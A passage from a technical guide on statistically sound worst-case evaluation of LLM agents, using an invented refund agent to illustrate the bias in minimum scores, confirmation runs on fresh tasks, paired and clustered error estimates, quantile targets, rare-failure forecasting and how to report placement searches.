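However, those models are old, and placement could carry over better than wording because positions in a context and steps in a task, unlike phrasings, have a natural order. More recent studies of placement give mixed evidence. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that many models shared a weak region in the middle. But von Recum and colleagues found that QwQ-32B did not always follow the usual pattern, and Bhope and colleagues found that the best order of examples varied between models.

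Broad regions therefore seem more likely than exact placements or orders to carry over between models. But none of these studies tested this directly by finding the worst placement on one model and then trying it on another. A tester could do so by running the old model's worst placement on the new model along with 20 placements chosen at random. If that placement were no worse than a random one on the new model, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all 20.

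A search method may carry over to a new version of a system better than the failures it finds. Sitorus and colleagues trained a network to steer other ships into the path of a ship with a collision-avoidance system. They report that the network could be made effective against a different version of that system. Unlike a fixed list of bad cases, the network reacts to what the ships do, so it can adjust when the new version steers differently.

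When a developer replaces the model behind the refund agent, the placements where the old model failed are a good place to start the new search, but they should not take up the whole budget. If the new model passes all of them, the developer has good evidence that the known faults are gone, but the new model may still fail at a placement that the old one handled well.

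## Telling a real worst case from noise

A search for the worst placement selects the lowest of many scores, each of which depends partly on luck. A placement may score lowest because the system does worse there or because a few runs happened to fail. Often both are true, so the tester has to run that placement again to see how much of the drop remains.

### How low the lowest score falls by chance

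Suppose a system has a 90% chance of getting any item right at any of ten placements, so placement makes no difference. A tester runs each item once at each placement. If the errors are independent, the chance that the system gets an item right at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The tester would report a per-item worst case of 35%, when the true figure is 90%.

Extra runs reduce this error slowly. With five runs of each item at each placement, the lowest of an item's ten success rates would average about 67%. With 100 runs, it would still average only about 85%.

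The lowest score also tends to fall as runs are added, even when the input stays the same. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses Worst@k, the lowest of k scores from repeated runs of the same case. A tester can use this measure as a baseline by comparing the lowest score from one run at each of ten placements with the lowest score from ten runs at one ordinary placement.

Real items also differ in difficulty. If item j has the same success rate pⱼ at every placement, the share of items the system gets right at all ten is the mean of pⱼ¹⁰. This is never less than the mean success rate raised to the tenth power, so 35% is the lowest result to expect when the average is 90% and placement has no effect. Three invented systems, each with an average of 90%, show the range:

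| Why the system fails | Items right at all ten placements |
|---|---|
| Each item has one placement at which the system always fails | 0% |
| Every run has a 10% chance of failing | 35% |
| The system always fails the same tenth of the items | 90% |

A result well below 35% would therefore be evidence that placement matters, but a result above 35% wouldn't rule it out. Real results may often be higher than they would be if errors were independent. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compared models' robustness to altered prompts with a random baseline and found that the models scored well above it on every benchmark.

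### The refund agent's lowest score

The coarse-to-fine search of the invented refund agent tested 49 placements, each on the same 40 tasks. Suppose the agent succeeded on only 22 of the 40 tasks (55%) at the lowest-scoring placement. Could this have happened if its true success rate were 80% at every placement?

Each score would then have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points. The lowest of 49 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.24 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest score would be about 80 − 2.24 × 6.3 = 66% by chance alone. A lowest score of 66% would not be evidence of a weak point.

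A score of 55% is harder to explain by chance. At one placement chosen in advance, the probability of 22 or fewer successes is

Σ C(40, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 22,

which is about 0.0003. But the tester looked at 49 placements and picked the lowest. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the probability by the number of placements, which gives at most about 0.015. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The events don't have to be independent, which is important here because every placement used the same tasks.

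Without a correction, a tester who flagged every placement with a probability below 5% would expect two or three false alarms among 49 harmless placements. Corrections also matter in published sweeps. In Context Rot Evaluation, most comparisons showed no significant drop after correction. The Bonferroni correction suits a claim about the single worst placement. To list weak placements for further work, a tester could instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list and misses fewer real problems.

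The figure of 0.015 depends heavily on the assumed 80%. If the true success rate were 75% everywhere, the probability of a score this low at one placement would be about 0.005 and the corrected figure would be 0.23, so a score of 55% would be unremarkable.

The search also chose its last 24 placements after seeing the first 25 scores. This does no harm if placement has no effect on any task, because every placement is then equally likely to give a low score. But if the agent averages 80% at every placement and different tasks fail at different placements, the search will move towards placements that are bad for these 40 tasks but no worse for tasks in general. A safer correction counts all 165 placements the search could have reached, which raises the figure to about 0.05. For more complicated searches, the number of reachable placements can be hard to work out.

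### The confirmation run

In a confirmation run, the tester avoids these problems by fixing the placement before collecting new data. The tester runs the agent at the suspect placement on 400 tasks that were not used in the search, once each. Suppose it succeeds on 252, or 63%. The standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 400) = 2.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 68%. This interval needs no correction for the 49 placements, because the tester chose this one before running the new tasks.

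The estimate rose from 55% to 63% although the agent didn't change. The search picked this placement for its low score, and a placement is more likely to be picked if the agent has bad luck in those runs. With a true success rate of 63%, the agent would succeed on about 25 of 40 tasks on average, and on 22 or fewer about one time in five. The tester should report 63% and leave out the original 40 runs, because including them would bring back some of the bias.

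Confirming several placements on fresh tasks and reporting only the lowest score also brings back some of the bias. If three placements all had a true success rate of 63%, the lowest of their three scores on 400 tasks each would be about 2 points too low on average. The tester can avoid this by reporting all three scores, or by using part of the fresh tasks to choose the worst placement and the rest to score it.

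*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this split for prompt search. The method fixes the shortlist of prompts, repeatedly divides a separate set of items into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, and averages the results. The paper also distinguishes the score of one chosen prompt from the average result of rerunning the whole search. Similarly, the refund agent's 63% describes one placement, not how bad a placement the search would find if rerun with other tasks.

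If the developer changes the agent's instructions because of the confirmation run and then tests the new instructions on the same 400 tasks, those tasks are no longer fresh, because they have become part of the search.

When no fresh tasks are available, a tester can estimate the bias from the search data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for leaderboards, where the highest scores tend to be too high and the lowest too low. Applied to placements, their method would work like this:

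1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
2. Find the placement with the lowest score on those m tasks, and subtract its score on all N tasks.
3. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller sample exaggerates the bias.

The result is negative, so subtracting it raises the lowest score. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the top model's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. But they assume a fixed set of models, while the refund search chose its placements as it went. They also warn that the method can overcorrect when the real differences are about as large as the noise. Testing on more tasks also reduces the bias, but halving it takes about four times as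 many tasks.

### Comparing two placements on the same tasks

The confirmation run measures success at one placement. To find out how much that placement lowers the success rate, the tester also needs a score at the reference placement, preferably on the same tasks. Suppose the tester runs the 400 fresh tasks there too, and the agent succeeds on 320 (these numbers are also invented).

| | Succeeds at the suspect placement | Fails at the suspect placement |
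|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at the reference placement | 228 | 92 |
| Fails at the reference placement | 24 | 56 |

The suspect placement lost 92 tasks and gained 24, a net loss of 68 tasks, or 17 points. For a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the two results for each task, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and calculates the standard error of the average difference. The standard error here is 2.6 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from 12 to 22 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different tasks would give a standard error of 3.1 points.

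Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain with the formula

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two scores. When the same tasks are hard in both conditions, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference shrinks.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. A comparison of two placements of the same input should benefit at least as much, since the placements share the model as well as the tasks.

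### What repeated runs can and can't separate

A score varies because the tester might have drawn easier or harder tasks, and because the model might have answered the same tasks differently. With n tasks and K runs of each, Miller writes the variance of the average score as

(V + W / K) / n

where V is the variance of the tasks' true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeated runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per task then reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

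This is why the confirmation run used 400 tasks once each. With Miller's values, that design gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while 80 tasks with five runs each, also 400 runs in total, give 3.8 points.

To measure the per-item worst case, the tester has to rerun each item several times at the placement where it did worst, because a single failure may be chance. In the earlier example where every run had a 10% chance of failing, 90% of these reruns would succeed. If each item instead had one placement where it always failed, and the search had found it, all the reruns would fail. The success rate in the reruns tends to be somewhat above the true per-item worst case, because the search may have missed the worst placement for some items.

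Results for individual items can also be unstable even when the average is steady. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested three models on 100 problems per task with several random seeds. Accuracy varied by at most 7 points in each experiment, but a measure based on which problems' answers changed varied by 13 to 43 points. A list of a model's weakest items may therefore change considerably after a rerun.

A simple check is a sham sweep, in which the tester runs the reference placement ten times, labels the runs as ten different placements, and looks for the worst. Any difference between these "placements" is due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test that compares two samples from the same model.

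One sham sweep may not be enough to measure the noise. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of claims that models improve themselves, a statistic meant to detect new abilities came to 0 out of 25 when measured once on an unchanged model, but averaged 5.8% over 110 such comparisons. Estimates based on four baselines were still unreliable, and they became reasonably stable only with nine.

### When the tasks are not independent

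The full refund sweep has 200 runs at each placement, but they come from only 40 tasks. Five runs of an impossible task provide five failures and very little new information. If each group of related results contains m results and the correlation within groups is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 67 independent ones. To allow for this, the tester can average the five runs of each task and then calculate the standard error from the 40 averages.

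Tasks can also be related, as when several questions share a passage or a tester writes many tasks from one template. One of Miller's examples is DROP, a reading test where accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much a small maths model's scores vary when problems share templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, compared with about 0.03 between coding tasks from the same software repository.

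Suppose the tester wrote the 400 fresh tasks by making ten versions of each of 40 templates. A correlation of 0.03 would hardly change the refund agent's interval of 58% to 68%, but a correlation of 0.74 would widen it to about 50% to 76%. The tester should therefore count templates as well as tasks when planning a confirmation run, and keep all versions of a template together in either the search set or the confirmation set.

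The tester can analyse clustered results by resampling whole templates, with all their tasks, runs and placements, and recalculating the score each time. This needs a fair number of templates, since with ten, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, supports paired comparisons, clustering and corrections for multiple tests.

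The usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes a normal distribution, is unreliable for small samples even when tasks are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with up to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. If an agent succeeds on all 40 tasks at some placement, the usual interval has zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, runs from 91% to 100%.

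None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in scoring. When a language model grades the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add error that testing more tasks won't remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that left out this error were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. The refund agent's tester can avoid the problem by checking the payment records directly.

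### When a low quantile is a better target than the minimum

The lowest score tends to fall as the tester adds placements, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) shows the same effect for altered prompts. A code-writing model's measured worst-case drop in performance grew as the number of altered versions of a test set rose from one to ten. The paper recommends five versions as a compromise between coverage and the amount of testing.

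A low quantile doesn't keep falling in this way. The 5% quantile of the placement scores, for example, is the smallest score x such that at least 5% of placements score x or lower, and it settles towards a fixed value as the tester samples more placements. This makes it a better target when there are too many placements to test, when the placement a user gets is random, or when the tester wants to compare studies of different sizes.

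Noise still pulls a low quantile down. If the refund agent's true success rate were 80% at every placement, the 5% quantile of scores based on 40 runs each would be about 70%. More placements wouldn't change that figure, but more runs at each placement would bring it closer to 80%.

The minimum is still the right target when an attacker can choose the placement, or when even one bad placement is unacceptable. Suppose the refund agent always fails when the payment call times out, and that call is always at step 9. The fault then affects exactly 5% of the placements (11 of 220, one for each depth). The 5% quantile would be zero, but the 10% quantile could be 80%, which would hide the fault.

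### Estimating quantiles from few runs

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate quantiles without running every item with every prompt. Their method, PromptEval, was designed for differently worded prompts, but a tester could use placements instead:

1. Run a small share of the combinations of placement and item, chosen so that each placement and each item appears about equally often.
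2. Give each placement i an ease θᵢ and each item j a difficulty βⱼ, and assume that the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).
3. Find the values that best fit the observed results.
4. Estimate each placement's score from its real results where they exist and from predicted probabilities elsewhere.
5. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantile.

The method needs fewer runs because each result helps estimate both a placement and an item. A placement doesn't look bad just because it happened to get hard items. The model can also use known features of each prompt. For placements, these could include the depth, the step and the tool called.

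Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks, with 100 or more prompts on each. It gave accurate estimates with as many evaluations as it takes to run between two and four prompts in full. Estimating the median often took only 200 results, about 1% of the total, but extreme quantiles took more. The researchers suggest the 5% quantile as a measure of what a user with no skill at writing prompts might get.

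PromptEval's formula ranks placements in the same order for every item, so it predicts that the placement with the lowest θ is the worst for all of them. The predicted per-item worst case therefore always equals the predicted score at the worst fixed placement, even when different items fail in different places. PromptEval can estimate how average scores vary across placements, but testers have to measure the per-item worst case directly.

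### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some failures are so rare that a sweep may never produce one. If 400 independent runs produce no double payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400, or 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a shop that handles 100,000 refunds would make about 750 double payments.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from smaller tests. They estimate the probability p, however small, that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above each one, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

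For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000 were correct to within a factor of ten. Across a wider set of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts also depend on which ten queries happen to score highest.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses related methods to estimate the chance that at least one of n future queries has a risk above some threshold. If a share F of queries is below the threshold, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. When one query in 1,000 is above it, 1,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one.

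To use such a forecast for the refund agent, the tester would sample pairs of tasks and placements at the rates they occur in use, and estimate the failure rate of each pair. Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling in most of their experiments by reading the probability of a particular output directly from the model. But a double payment depends on a whole trajectory, so the tester would have to run the agent many times on each pair to estimate how likely a double payment is. The forecast would also miss any failure that needs conditions absent from the test, such as two time-outs in one run.

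## Reporting the result and judging what it supports

A worst-case score depends on which placements the tester allowed and how thoroughly the tester searched them, so a figure like "63% at worst" is hard to interpret on its own. A report should also include:

1. The admissible set, and when the tester fixed it. A developer can raise a worst-case score simply by leaving out the bad placements.
2. The coordinates. "Halfway" could mean half the starting context, half the context window or half the run.
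3. The search method and its budget, meaning the number of placements, tasks and repeated runs. The lowest score tends to fall as a search gets bigger.
4. The score at each placement, with the number of runs behind it. One bad step and a wide weak region need different repairs.
5. The average, and how much weight each placement had in it.
6. The confirmed worst placement, with an interval based on fresh runs.
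7. Excluded runs, with the number and the reason.
8. The regions the tester did not test.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend disclosing the provider, the model's settings, the output limit and the random seeds, and reporting placements that made no difference. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's scores stayed steady across placements when the filler was worked solutions. Without that result, readers couldn't tell that the model's weakness in the middle depended on the filler.

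Two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in how their scores vary with a fact's depth in the context. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested four models at various depths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at exactly 50% depth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to nearly 50% on logical inference across the middle of the context and recovered towards the end. A developer using GPT-5 mini may need to avoid only one depth, but one using Haiku 4.5 should keep important facts out of the whole middle.

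Exclusions can also change what the results appear to show. Zhang and colleagues left a tenth model, GLM-4-9B, out of their main comparison because its baseline was unreliable. In a context of 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, the model scored 65% with the problem at the end and 8% with the problem in the middle, which would have been the second-largest drop at that length. Leaving it out is defensible, and readers can judge the decision for themselves because the paper gives the reason and the scores.

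### A model report for the refund agent

All the figures in this report are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Admissible set | 220 placements: 11 depths for the policy sentence × 20 steps for one time-out, fixed before the first run |
| Coordinates | Depth as a share of the starting context; step as the number of the tool call |
| Search | A grid of 25 placements, then the neighbours of the three lowest; 49 placements, 40 tasks run once at each, 1,960 runs |
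| Curve | Chart attached; each score has a margin of error of about 12 points |
| Average | 80% over the 25 grid placements, equally weighted |
| Typical score | 80% at the reference placement (320 of 400 fresh tasks; 95% interval 76% to 84%) |
| Worst placement found | 63% with the policy sentence at 50% depth and the time-out at step 14 (252 of the same 400 tasks; 58% to 68%) |
| Difference | 17 points (12 to 22) |
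| Excluded runs | None; runs that ended before the time-out count in the score |
| Not tested | 171 placements, including all 55 at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20; other filler; two time-outs in one run |

The report describes 63% as the score at the worst placement found, because one of the 171 untested placements may be worse. This figure estimates the score when every task uses the same worst placement. Estimating the score when the worst placement is chosen separately for each task would require repeated runs of each task.

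### What benchmarks and developers report

Few published long-context results contain this much detail. Zhang and colleagues, who found that none of 11 long-context benchmarks controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks, grouped them by how each one handles position:

| Treatment of position | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The main variable | Needle-in-a-haystack, RULER |
| Controlled, but secondary | BABILong, LongReason |
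| Controlled in some tasks only | InfiniteBench |
| Not controlled | LongBench, SCROLLS, ZeroSCROLLS, L-Eval, LooGLE, 100-LongBench |

The two benchmarks in the first row mainly test retrieval. LongReason tests reasoning, but it only compares putting the question before the background text with putting it after, so it can't detect a weakness in the middle. 100-LongBench shuffles its documents, which makes one position less likely to dominate the average, but the results still don't show which positions are weak.

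The same paper checks whether the developers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 published results for seven families of long-context benchmarks. On 10 May 2026, the researchers searched the developers' official technical reports, model cards, announcements and documentation. None of the 28 possible entries, one per developer for each benchmark family, appeared in a main results table. Four appeared in secondary tables, and three of those were for a small stand-in model that GLM-5.1's developer used to justify a design choice. The main tables did contain 20 of the 28 possible entries for tests of coding and agents.

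The audit is good evidence that these developers did not emphasise the seven families, but weaker evidence about position. One of the seven, LongBench, doesn't control position, so including its score in every main table would have filled four entries without revealing any weak placement. The audit also leaves out two long-context tests that other developers use, and it covers no American developer.

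Those two tests are MRCR, in which a model finds one of several similar items in a long conversation, and GraphWalks, in which it traces connections through a long list of links. They are the only tests in the long-context section of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Agentpedia, a website for developers, reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on one part of GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gives only one GraphWalks score for each of two newer models, 96.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

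None of these figures shows where in the context a model went wrong. Developers could report this for MRCR with little extra work, because they know where the requested item is in every test and could sort their existing results by position. GraphWalks results are harder to break down this way because the relevant links may be scattered through the context.

### What official guidance recommends

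In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to state what they left out and to document each change to the test, with the reason and the effect on the results. In a placement search, this record would include every change the tester made to the grid after seeing some scores. The guide leaves out the interpretation of results, but it notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the test conditions), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility (someone else who repeats the test gets the same result).

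Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes analysis and reporting as the last of three stages in NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a separate publication on statistics, warns that benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance, or misstate uncertainty. Confusion between kinds of performance is especially likely with a worst-case score, because a reader may mistake the score at the worst fixed placement for one that uses the worst placement for each item.

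NIST says in its notice about the draft that consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge, and *EvalCards* (2025) argues that reporting standards have not kept pace with the field. Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators report accuracy at each position as well as the average, and test at least one position away from the two ends.

### Comparing two systems fairly

A system tends to look worse if its tester searches harder. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time at every placement, and the tester runs 40 tasks at each placement. If the tester tries 10 placements for the first agent and 100 for the second, the first agent's lowest score will average about 70% and the second's about 64%.

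A confirmation run removes this kind of difference, because both agents will score about 80% on fresh tasks. But it can't help if the smaller search missed a real weak point. If both agents always fail at 2% of placements, a random sample of 10 placements has an 18% chance of including one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. The agent tested with 100 placements will probably get a confirmed score of 0%, and the agent tested with 10 will probably get 80%, even though they are equally weak.

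To compare two systems fairly, the tester should use the same search method for both, with the same number of placements, tasks and repeats. Even with equal numbers of runs, the comparison is unfair if someone spent weeks adjusting the search to one model and then ran it on the other without adjustment. If the budgets have already differed, the tester can run both systems on fresh tasks at every bad placement found for either. This compares them at the same placements, though it doesn't give the true minimum for either system.

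The admissible sets should match too, at least when the aim is to compare models. A comparison of complete products should instead test each one only at the placements its software allows. If one shop's software always puts the policy sentence first and another's lets it appear anywhere, the first shop has removed most of the risky placements by design. Testing its agent at depths that can't occur would ignore that advantage.

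Even when the tests match, choosing each system's worst condition separately can change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compare nine models at 8,000 tokens, using the worst filler for each model, and warn that the results were not measured under the same conditions. On that basis, Qwen 2.5-7B did worse than MiMo-v2-Flash, losing 86 points to MiMo's 76. But Qwen's worst filler was worked solutions, while MiMo's was unanswered questions. In the paper's pooled results with unanswered questions for both, Qwen lost 54 points and MiMo lost 75. Developers who know what surrounds the important text in their product should compare models with that filler, while those who don't know may prefer to compare the worst cases.

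### Rare placements and serious failures

A developer might object that the worst placement is too rare to matter. If the refund agent's worst placement occurs in 3% of real runs, it lowers the average by only 0.03 × 17 ≈ 0.5 points. The developer could probably improve the average more by fixing a fault that affects every run.

Whether half a point matters depends on the failures behind it. Out of 100,000 refunds, 3,000 would fall at the bad placement, and about 510 of those would fail because of it. If staff could correct each failure for $5, the total cost would be $2,550, and the shop might sensibly leave the fault alone. But if 50 of the failures were wrong payments averaging $400 that the shop couldn't recover, those alone would cost $20,000. (These figures are invented too.)

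To include both frequency and harm, the tester can calculate the expected cost per run:

Σ_p w(p) × Σ_k r(p, k) × h(k)

Here w(p) is the share of real runs with placement p, r(p, k) is the rate of failure type k at that placement, and h(k) is the harm from one such failure. The report therefore needs separate counts of wrong payments and late refunds, because a single success rate gives them equal weight.

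This formula works best when money can repair the harm. Average cost is a poor guide if an agent could delete the only copy of a patient's records. In that case, the developer may want a maximum failure rate that applies at every placement, however rare, and the worst-case score shows whether the agent meets it. If that score is 63% and a single failure can't be undone, the developer would be right to block the release even though the average barely changes.

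The bad placement may not stay at a frequency of 3%. If a slower payment service and a new search tool made it ten times as common, the loss would grow to 5.1 points. If an attacker could choose the placement every time, the loss would be the full 17 points. The failures may also fall on the same people each time, such as customers whose bank often causes a time-out at that step, and the average over all customers would then be a poor description of the service they get.

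### Repairs that fit only the tested placements

If a report names the worst placement, some developers may fix only that one. For example, the refund agent's developer could add an instruction to reread the policy after a time-out at step 14. The score at step 14 would recover, but the agent might still make the same mistake after a time-out at step 13. To detect such a narrow fix, the tester can leave some placements out of the report and retest them once the developer has made changes.

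The tester should hold out some confirmed weak placements as well as random ones, because the agent will already do well on most random placements, leaving their scores little room to improve. Suppose the tester had confirmed a second weak placement at 65% and told the developer only about the first. If the first rises from 63% to 80% after the repair and the second stays at 65%, the repair was too narrow. If both rise to 80%, it probably fixed a shared cause. Holding out whole steps or a whole type of filler is a stricter test, because the developer then has no nearby results to work from.

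Evaluators already do something similar with test questions. The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

Withholding a placement that exposes a fault, unlike withholding an ordinary test question, leaves the fault in the product. Before release, the tester can hold the placement back for one round of repairs and then disclose it. If the agent is already in use and the fault can cause serious harm, the tester should disclose the placement at once and look for others to hold out. The tester also needs to replace held-out placements after a few rounds, because each time the developer learns whether a repair passed, they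 can tailor the next one to the same placements.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the search of the refund agent had found no double payments. The tester could report that there were none in 1,960 runs at 49 placements, but not that the agent never pays twice. The other 171 placements were never tested. Even at a tested placement, an agent that pays twice in 2% of runs has a 45% chance of completing 40 runs without a double payment. The scoring might also have missed a second payment, for example if it checked only the agent's final message.

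A clean result is stronger evidence if the search is known to find the kind of fault being tested for. To measure this, a colleague can alter the agent so that it always pays twice at one placement kept secret from the tester, who then runs the search as planned. Repeating this with, say, 20 different placements gives a rough detection rate. It would also expose the gap in the refund agent's search, which could never find a fault planted at step 8. The detection rate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and a real fault that appears in only one run in fifty will be much harder to find.

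### Why a repair needs a new search

If a repair raises the refund agent's score on its worst known placement from 63% to 80%, another placement becomes the worst, possibly one the tester has never tried. Rerunning the old placement shows only that the known fault is gone.

A repair can also create a new weak point or move the old one, as moving the instructions did in Li and colleagues' test on United Nations reports. Replacing the model can have mixed effects. In Zhang and colleagues' 8,000-token tests with worked solutions, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost slightly less in the middle than the older MiMo-v2-Flash on maths problems, but more on science questions. Chance may explain some of this, but a developer who retested only the maths problems would have seen no sign of a new weakness.

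The cheapest first step after a repair is to rerun the known bad placements, because a wider search is pointless if the repair hasn't worked. If the system passes, the tester should repeat the search over the whole admissible set and confirm the new worst placement on tasks that played no part in the repair. For the refund agent, the search would take 1,960 runs and the confirmation 800, which would cost about $1,800 at the 66 cents a run that Gulati and colleagues paid.
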